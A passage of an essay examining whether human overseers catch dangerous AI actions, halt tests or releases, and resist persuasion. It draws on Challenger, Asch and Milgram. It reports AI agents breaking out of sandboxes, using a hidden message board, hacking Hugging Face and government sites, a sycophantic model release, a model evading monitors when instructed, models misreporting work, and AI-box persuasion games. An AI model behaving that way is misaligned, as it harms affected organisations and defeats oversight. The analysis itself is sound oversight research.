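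The company would also have to vary the workload at random. Users who see many prompts may be doing riskier work or have less experience, so comparing them with users who see few would confuse the effect of workload with the effects of risk and experience. In a setting where mistakes can be undone, the company could give some users a filter that sends them 20 requests a day and others one that sends 200.

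Measuring the effect of workload takes many requests when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose the company wants to know whether people catch 90% of dangerous actions on a light day but only 70% on a heavy one. By a standard calculation, it needs about 60 dangerous actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. That means about 6,000 requests per group if one in 100 is dangerous, or about 600,000 if one in 10,000 is, and the experts would have to find the dangerous ones. Planting harmless test errors would reduce this work, provided users treated them like real ones.

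What a company should do depends on how well people catch dangerous actions as requests accumulate. If they still caught most of them at the two-hundredth request, the main argument for automated approval would be convenience, and a cautious company could reasonably ask users to review more actions. If the catch rate collapsed after the first 50, every unnecessary prompt would reduce safety, and a company that added prompts after an incident could be making the next one more likely. If people missed most subtle errors even at the first request, neither rest nor a shorter queue would help much, and Green's argument would be hard to reject.

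## Whether people with the power to stop a test or release use it

Someone who notices a problem still has to act on it. Experiments reveal little about this step because volunteers lose nothing by flagging an error. At an AI company, stopping a test can waste a week of expensive computing, and stopping a release can mean breaking promises to customers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from later accounts of real decisions by the companies or their employees. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of the decisions that preceded the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

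### What OpenAI's staff decided before the break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. They had shared what they learned on a message board that nobody had meant them to have.

Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, an internal team noticed around May 26 that an agent was using a message board of this kind and that agents had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI does not explain what the team did with this information.

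On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity. The on-call responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the message board, which agents had set up in the company's internal software store. The responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had taken control of the store the day before and kept it for another week.

Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the software store. Responders investigated the next day, and this time they found signs of an intruder with an administrator's powers. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

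Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alarm led OpenAI to investigate and stop ExploitGym, and on July 20 it linked its own agents to the attack. It then acted quickly, and by July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

Each earlier decision makes some sense as the answer to a narrow question. In June the responders asked what had set off the alarm and traced it to a hacking test. The agents were acting outside the test's limits, and identifying them did not change that. But a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alarm may have seemed to need no further explanation. In July the responders asked how an intruder had taken over a piece of software, then repaired the software, which is a normal response to a security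 flaw. A specialist in model behaviour might have asked why the agents were trying to get out, and whether they would look for another route. OpenAI now says that such incidents can require expertise from several specialist teams.

It is also unclear who could have stopped the test in June. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised", which suggests the decision may have belonged to someone else. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". The responders may have had the authority to stop the test and chosen not to use it, or they may have been unsure that they had it.

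OpenAI published the technical report and the post on August 26. It wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote slightly more strongly that they "should have", and it listed weak escalation among the causes of the incident. Neither document gives the responders' reasons for their advice or mentions a deadline, a budget or a commercial motive in connection with it, so the incident is not evidence that commercial pressure stops people from halting a test.

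The company adds that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test. The test had continued after the June alarm, two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI did stop a different model for similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that on July 20, a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described pausing a pre-release model that had escaped its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had restored limited internal access several weeks before that announcement and reported no serious circumvention of its new safeguards since. A forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, objects that OpenAI had left its deployment safeguards off during the test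 that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was therefore willing to stop a model for leaving its sandbox, but it had not applied the lesson from its internal use of models to that test.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed, and all seven people on board died. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, the shuttle had returned safely, and the engineers had studied the damage and judged it tolerable. They had first treated the damage as a warning, but gradually came to expect it.

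Normalisation of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because they keep ending well. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the rules, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

Parts of the OpenAI story fit. The company's standard was that these agents should stay off the internet. In May, agents broke it without causing obvious harm. In June, responders saw agents go beyond the test and let it continue. OpenAI also calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, a "long-standing problem" that affects every current frontier model. Staff who often see agents cheat may treat a new case as routine.

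Other parts of the comparison with Vaughan's shuttle engineers do not fit. Those engineers knew about the earlier damage and explained it away together. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July crash did not know what another team had seen in May, so they could not have grown used to the message board. The July responders also did not accept what they found as normal, since they took the software store offline. The whole sequence lasted about six weeks, while the shuttle engineers had years to change their expectations.

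Another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", explains July better. She used the term for the way an organisation's division of labour keeps information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. One OpenAI team knew agents had reached the internet, responders knew agents were leaving each other messages, and the leaders knew an intruder had taken over the software store. Someone who knew all three facts would have had a much better reason to keep the tests closed on July 7.

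If responders had grown used to escapes, a company would need a limit they could not relax by themselves. If the knowledge was scattered, it would need a shared record of unusual behaviour and somebody responsible for reading it. The responders' messages from June 27 might show which problem was larger. A remark that agents do this all the time would suggest normalisation, while surprise, followed by a belief that the agents could do no harm, would suggest a simple misjudgement.

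Writers also use the term more loosely. The essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* applies it to vendors that sell AI agents while warning customers that attackers may take control of the agents, and attributes this to incentives that reward speed over security. That may be true of the industry, but showing it would require evidence about products and sales, which OpenAI's account of its responders does not provide.

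### Releases with a launch date

Commercial pressure is easier to see in decisions about releases. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first major model the company tested under its Preparedness Framework, and the company invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A *Washington Post* article carried by the Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. Three people told the newspaper that some safety team members had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

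OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the schedule was tight and "this was just not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed beforehand and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. The company promised to allow more time in future.

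The team and company leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let an overseer reject the new version without cancelling the launch. Nobody had to use the fallback, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would have kept to the plan. Many employees had expected the new version to pass.

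Shortening a test indirectly makes people less likely to stop a release, because no one stops one over a danger they have not found. A company that allows one week for testing will face fewer hard decisions about stopping than one that allows six months.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months in. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

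OpenAI's reply is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark overnight. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, because people need time to find them by experimenting with a model and following up on surprises. To judge how much the shorter schedule weakened the testing, an outside assessor would need to know when testers found each serious problem. If they found nearly all of them in the first week, OpenAI lost little by stopping there.

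On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers had doubts about. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in an account published on May 2. The update had scored well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style. None of them had identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company released the update based on the favourable results, and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches over problems of this kind even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user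 data looked good.

This is a clearer case of people not acting on a warning than either the June alarm or the rushed tests of 2024. The decision-makers had the testers' opinion and the power to wait, but they released the update. The opinion was vague, though, and whether they should have acted on it depends on how often such opinions are right.

Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of them harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 20, including four of the harmful ones. Delaying all 20 would catch four harmful updates and hold up 16 good ones. Since one in five of the delayed updates is harmful, the delays are worthwhile if a harmful update does more than five times as much damage as a delay. That condition is easily met when a delay lasts a few days and an update reaches hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI has not published the real figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the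 signal it ignored was reliable.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has also held back models that it could have released. In July 2025 it was about to publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Sam Altman delayed the launch a second time, indefinitely, to allow for more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies. That difference gave OpenAI a stronger reason to delay the open-weight model, and may have made the update seem safer to launch than it was.

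The Astra delay of August 2026 was larger. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House about its plans to delay the release.

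OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers used the time to strengthen and attack OpenAI's own research environments, and that this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, as it announced a few days later. It released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the release was delayed.

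A written rule helped produce this expensive decision. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pause development of a model at the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards. GovAI had argued that a strict rule gives everyone a motive to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. In this case, OpenAI's staff paused training before they were sure the model had crossed it.

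The effect of the same rule also depends heavily on who applies it. In July, safety experts told Fortune that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in might already have crossed into a category that required a pause (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI did stop the research model, but as part of its response to the break-in, and it gave no model the formal Critical rating until Astra.

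OpenAI's leaders also decided on the pause under unusual public pressure. Two weeks earlier, the company had admitted that its agents had hacked another business, Hugging Face, and the criticism had made it riskier to carry on as before. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*) that he thought the effort was legitimate, and that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, although the hack had made them more urgent. A company may pause because its leaders are worried, because its staff and the public are watching, or both, so the Astra pause doesn't show what OpenAI would do about a danger that only its own employees knew of.

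Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, as did work on products for customers. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should be judged on whether they give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety. On that measure, the 27 days had mixed results. OpenAI built a version of its hardest hacking tasks in which models could try to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model with that weakness because it judged Astra to be better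 behaved overall.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI stopped again, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

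In both the sycophancy case and the September decision, OpenAI's own experts had doubts about how a model behaved, but in September the company delayed the release. It may have learned from its earlier mistake, the evidence may have been stronger, or the public mood may have made a delay easier. OpenAI has not published enough about the decision for outsiders to tell how much each of these mattered. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the delay but said that people outside the company need a way to find out how it makes such decisions.

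All these announced pauses came from people senior enough to change the company's plans, and they usually had days to decide. They could consult colleagues, prepare an explanation and share the blame if the delay proved unnecessary. A responder who gets an alarm has less time, less authority and fewer people to share responsibility with. A chief executive's willingness to postpone a launch therefore does not show that an employee on the night shift will feel free to halt an experiment.

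### Anthropic's case for continuing

In August, while OpenAI was pausing work, Anthropic argued that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page Risk Report, according to Axios. Anthropic published the report on August 14 and said the safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary.

The argument is reasonable in principle, because a pause gives a company time to put safeguards in place, and a company with adequate safeguards gains little from one. An overseer who lets work continue for this reason has used their authority properly. But the argument holds only if the safeguards are running and the company can tell whether they are adequate, and the Risk Report contains reasons to doubt both.

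Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also described an unreleased system, Model 2, that its staff used heavily. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in models' capabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic also failed to apply the classifiers that block help with biological weapons to its contractors' conversations with its models.

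For most of a year Anthropic had a gap in one of its main protections, which weakens an argument that relies on those protections being in place. None of this proves that Anthropic should have paused. It still considered the risk low, and the missing classifiers concerned a limited group of people.

Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and never intends to release. If so, Model 2 should not count as a case of someone stopping a release, although some people took the decision not to release it as a sign of restraint.

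Anthropic has a better example from the autumn. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that employees of both companies feared executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might slow down "even when it costs us", and pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model, which had allowed time for more security. Parekh put this delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic chose to lose that time in a close race, although no law required it. However, the company postponed work that had not begun, which is easier than interrupting an experiment that people have already spent weeks on.

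The employees' fears deserve some weight, because Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. But the fears are about what executives will do rather than anything they have done. An account of a particular release that staff thought dangerous and executives approved would be stronger evidence.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody hears about

Everyone who reads about the June 27 alarm knows what happened in July. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those people rated the ending as more predictable than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had affected their ratings. A reader of OpenAI's report may similarly feel that the responders should obviously have stopped the test.

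OpenAI could check this by asking responders from other companies which tests they would stop, without telling them the outcomes. They would see what OpenAI's responders knew on June 27, mixed in with the details of alarms that came to nothing. If most would have stopped ExploitGym, the June advice was poor by the standards of the profession. If most would have let it run, OpenAI's responders made an ordinary decision, and the company should look harder at its rules and at what it tells its staff.

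The known cases are also a skewed sample, because the public usually hears about a decision to continue when it ends badly and about a decision to stop when the company announces it. The table below describes two invented companies. In one year, each had 20 alarms that pointed to a real danger.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that staff stopped | 19 | 2 |
| Tests that continued without visible harm | 0 | 17 |
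| Tests that continued and led to a public break-in | 1 | 1 |

Company A's staff nearly always stop when they should, while Company B's almost never do and have been lucky. A newspaper reader would see one break-in at each company and might judge them equally careless. If Company B announced its two stops and Company A did not announce its 19, Company B would seem more cautious.

The Challenger launch shows how much people can miss by looking only at bad outcomes. The evening before, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the seals. The people discussing the launch looked at earlier flights with damaged seals. Temperature did not seem to matter much, because those flights had taken place in both warm and cool weather. A pattern appeared when the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had suffered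 damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

Selection can also make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. Outsiders know about the June 27 advice because OpenAI published it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, but there has been no comparable account of what their responders decided. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones Anthropic admitted in August. The disclosures moderately improved his opinion of the company, provided they had not left out the worst.

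In the known cases, staff at a leading company have seen serious warnings and let work continue, and executives at the same company have stopped expensive work before any outsider forced them to. These cases cannot show which is more common, or whether people are less likely to stop when a launch is near.

### What companies would have to record

A company could answer these questions by keeping a short record of every serious alarm. It would include what the responder saw, who had the authority to stop the work, what that person decided and why, how long any stop lasted, and who approved the restart. The responder would have to write down the reasons before anyone knew the outcome. For each release, the company would record the planned date, how long testers had, any objections, and the actual date. It would also need to note which models it had never intended to release, so it could not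 later present withholding them as restraint.

Reviewers who did not know what the staff had decided would then judge which alarms justified a stop. The company could use their verdicts to calculate how often staff stopped when they should have, and how often they stopped without good reason. Both figures matter, because a team that halted every test would stop all the dangerous ones but get little work done.

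The same records could show whether commercial pressure affects responders. Suppose reviewers find that staff stopped work after 20 of the 40 alarms that justified a stop in the month before a launch, and after 30 of 40 such alarms at other times of the year. A gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. It would be much better evidence than anonymous complaints or company denials, although analysts would have to check that the two groups of alarms were similar. If the rates were the same, critics would have to look for the effects of commercial pressure elsewhere, such as in the time allowed for testing.

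The large AI companies probably have enough cases to study whether people use their power to stop a test or release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* links to an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most are presumably minor, but even a small fraction would provide far more evidence than the few decisions that have become public.

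Companies have little reason to publish such records voluntarily, since each missed stop could come up in a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but the duty begins only when a model goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The law therefore does not yet cover cases like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which never went on the market. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

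American prosecutors may obtain some of the missing evidence first. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-in, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. Those documents may include what the responders wrote on June 27 when they advised that the test could continue.

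## Whether overseers can be talked out of their judgement

People sometimes withdraw a warning before anyone has to act on it. New evidence is a good reason to do so, but people also give way to a unanimous group, an impatient customer or a superior who asks whether they are sure. A language model can now give them a plausible argument for almost any conclusion.

### Groups and authorities

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Students working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. Asch also put students, one at a time, into groups whose other members were secretly working for him and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer aloud. When this happened, the 123 students in his main series went along with the group about 37% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

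The group's unanimity mattered more than its size. Three people had nearly as much influence as a larger group, but a single ally who gave the right answer cut errors by about three-quarters. Conformity also fell sharply when students could write their answers privately, which suggests that some of them knew the right answer but were reluctant to say it.

Later results vary. In 1980 Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer repeated the experiment with British science and engineering students and saw one conforming answer in 396 trials. In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader reported that about a third of Swiss students' answers conformed, and that paying for correct answers reduced this only to about a quarter.

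Test results on an AI model are rarely as clear as the lines on a card in Asch's conformity experiments. This uncertainty probably makes an overseer more willing to follow a group, but it also makes following more reasonable, since a reading shared by three colleagues is some evidence that the reading is right.

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s tested obedience to authority. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers were not supposed to know that. In the version Milgram published first, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

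Obedience depended heavily on the setting. About a fifth of volunteers gave the maximum shock when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and four of 40 did when two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue. Nobody gave the maximum shock when two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on.

Gina Perry studied Milgram's recordings and found that the experimenter often went beyond his script to press reluctant volunteers, and that many volunteers suspected a trick. Those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Still, in Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, 70% of volunteers were willing to continue past 150 volts, the point at which the person supposedly being shocked first demanded to be let out.

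Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's volunteers kept giving shocks because they believed in the research, and point out that a blunt order to go on was the least effective prompt. If they are right, employees who believe in their company's mission may be easier to talk out of their judgement than employees who merely fear the boss.

### The call before the Challenger launch

Asch and Milgram studied strangers with no professional duty to resist. The engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, had such a duty and at first carried it out. In a conference call on the evening of January 27, 1986, they advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The presidential commission led by William Rogers reconstructed the call from testimony.

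Forecasters expected freezing temperatures, and the engineers feared that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would be too stiff to close in time. On the coldest earlier launch, with the seals at 53°F, an unusual amount of hot gas had leaked past them. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

NASA's booster managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy questioned the data, which also showed a leak at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

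Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, made their case again and gave up when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said management would have to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, would not sign the new recommendation, so a manager in Utah did. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

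Nobody learned anything new about the seals during that half-hour. The managers pointed to a backup seal and to tests in which a seal still worked after losing three times as much material as any seal had lost in flight, but they already had this information when the company first advised against launching. The commission concluded that the managers changed their position at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

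Diane Vaughan, who traced normalisation of deviance through the earlier flights, judged the call less harshly. NASA normally expected engineers to back their recommendations with numbers, and these engineers could not show that 53°F was the right limit. On her reading, Mulloy asked what a good reviewer should ask.

Lund testified that he was used to having to prove that a rocket was ready to fly, but that night he felt that Thiokol had to prove it was not. With the burden of proof reversed, even a fair question could lead to a bad decision, because whoever carries that burden tends to lose when the evidence is incomplete. An adviser on an AI release is in the same position if colleagues ask for proof that a model is dangerous instead of asking whether it is safe.

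### Sixteen employees and a capability threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether Claude Opus 4.6 could match an entry-level researcher, which was the company's old threshold for automated research. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer show it fell short. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

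The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in the respondent's area within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it carry out long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help or reporting very little benefit from using it. Anthropic wrote that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16, and wrote in its Risk Report that month that "none of the participants" believed the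 model met the threshold.

METR assessed this part of the Risk Report and published its findings in May, under terms that would have let Anthropic veto them. One problem, according to METR, was that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error.

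METR rated the answer options as an equally significant problem. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have produced the same unanimous "unlikely" whether all 16 employees thought the chance was zero or 45%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the next safety level, and its opening line described staff answers as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor people to the company's expectation, but rated the problem as minor.

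METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them. It rated this problem as minor too.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based that conclusion mainly on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had taken over a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report.

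### Why the count could only fall

Suppose that A people first give an alarming answer, that w of them withdraw it when someone asks again, and that n of the others would switch to an alarming answer if someone asked them again too. Rechecking everybody gives a final count of

A − w + n

Rechecking only the alarming answers gives A − w. Since A is 5, the result must be between 0 and 5, whatever the other 11 people really think.

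This can make a survey less accurate even if every conversation is fair. In an invented example that starts with Anthropic's split of five and 11, six of the 16 staff really think the model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and answer "unlikely". One of the other ten makes the opposite mistake and gives an alarming answer.

| Stage | Number who say the threshold is met |
|---|---|
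| True opinion | 6 |
| First survey | 5 |
| After rechecking the five alarming answers | 4 |
| After rechecking all 16 answers | 6 |

The selective recheck corrects a real mistake and moves the total further from the truth, because the two opposite mistakes stay in place.

Selective checking does little harm if nearly all the mistakes erred on the alarming side, and Anthropic can argue that they did. Its threshold was demanding, so staff may have been more likely to mistake it for an easier one than a harder one. People also tend to overrate how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. However, the survey's wording may have pushed people towards reassuring answers.

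Anthropic could have found out by testing everyone's answers for consistency in the same way. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. An answer of "unlikely" from somebody near the top of that range would have justified a conversation as much as a low estimate from somebody who answered "likely".

Mild pressure alone probably does not explain the result. If each of the five had an independent one-in-three chance of giving way without being convinced, the chance of at least four doing so would be less than 5%. A shared misunderstanding is a more natural explanation. But this calculation would not apply if the same person put the same leading question to all five, because their answers would then tend to change together. The messages would show whether that happened.

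The follow-ups probably did not change the decision. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many alarming answers would mean a model had crossed the threshold, and it expected a model that had crossed it to receive many, from most of the company's research areas. It could have published "five of 16" and still ruled that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It also chose to publish a report on the risks of a misaligned model, which crossing the threshold would have required.

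The follow-ups did make the staff look less divided. The system card gives the original split, but readers of the Risk Report's summary saw a unanimous staff. Asch's results suggest why this also matters inside a company, since an employee who believes that none of 16 colleagues saw a problem has less reason to raise one next time.

### From a survey to an impression

Anthropic handled its next survey more openly. In April 2026 it asked 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic published those figures without contacting anyone again, but said it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before. That may be right, but the company had never followed up in this way with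 people who gave reassuring answers, so it could not know whether their estimates would go up.

By then the survey mattered less. Anthropic had moved to its higher threshold, and it ruled that Mythos Preview fell short of it mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers in daily work. Anthropic calls this a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching how research was going, and admits that the basis is hard to make "legible" to outsiders. Experience of daily use was also the most important factor in judging the later models Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

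Daily use is in some ways better evidence than a one-line survey question, because people see the model fail at real tasks. Among 886 ordinary uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described such weaknesses in general terms without quoting examples. But one officer's impression, formed through conversations, is at least as open to influence as a follow-up message, and it leaves no count for an outsider to correct. METR could correct the count in the February survey because Anthropic had asked 16 people a fixed question.

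Outside testing has so far supported the company's conclusions. After ten working days with Mythos 5.1, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they put at about fourfold on average. That suspicion gives some support to the view that alarming survey answers were too high. Anthropic published both assessments in its system card for Mythos 5.1.

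Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, expects that if a leading company's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way round it. He also expects these companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically falls short of the threshold. He would prefer them to honour the threshold even when it seems pointless, because people rushing towards a release will find reasons why it should not apply. His objection holds even if everyone is honest, because a team can talk itself out of a judgement by considering reasonable arguments for only one side.

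### Two early warnings about persuasive machines

AI models already help the people who evaluate them. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software for evaluating that same model, analyse the results and fix faults "under time pressure". Anthropic found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A future model in this position could influence its own assessment. It is less clear whether a model could change the mind of an overseer who had already decided that something was wrong.

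Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried to show in 2002 that an AI could persuade a person to release it. In his AI-box games, he played an AI confined to a computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They communicated only by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had said beforehand that no AI could persuade them, and would win a small sum by refusing. Yudkowsky won the first two games. He later played three more for thousands of dollars, won one and lost two, and then stopped.

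The games are weak evidence about how often this would happen. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in the subject, they had to keep talking, and they knew that no real AI would escape. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether Yudkowsky won with a good argument, an appeal to the value of publicising the risk, or emotional pressure. The games do show that someone's confidence that they will refuse does not reliably predict what they will do two hours later.

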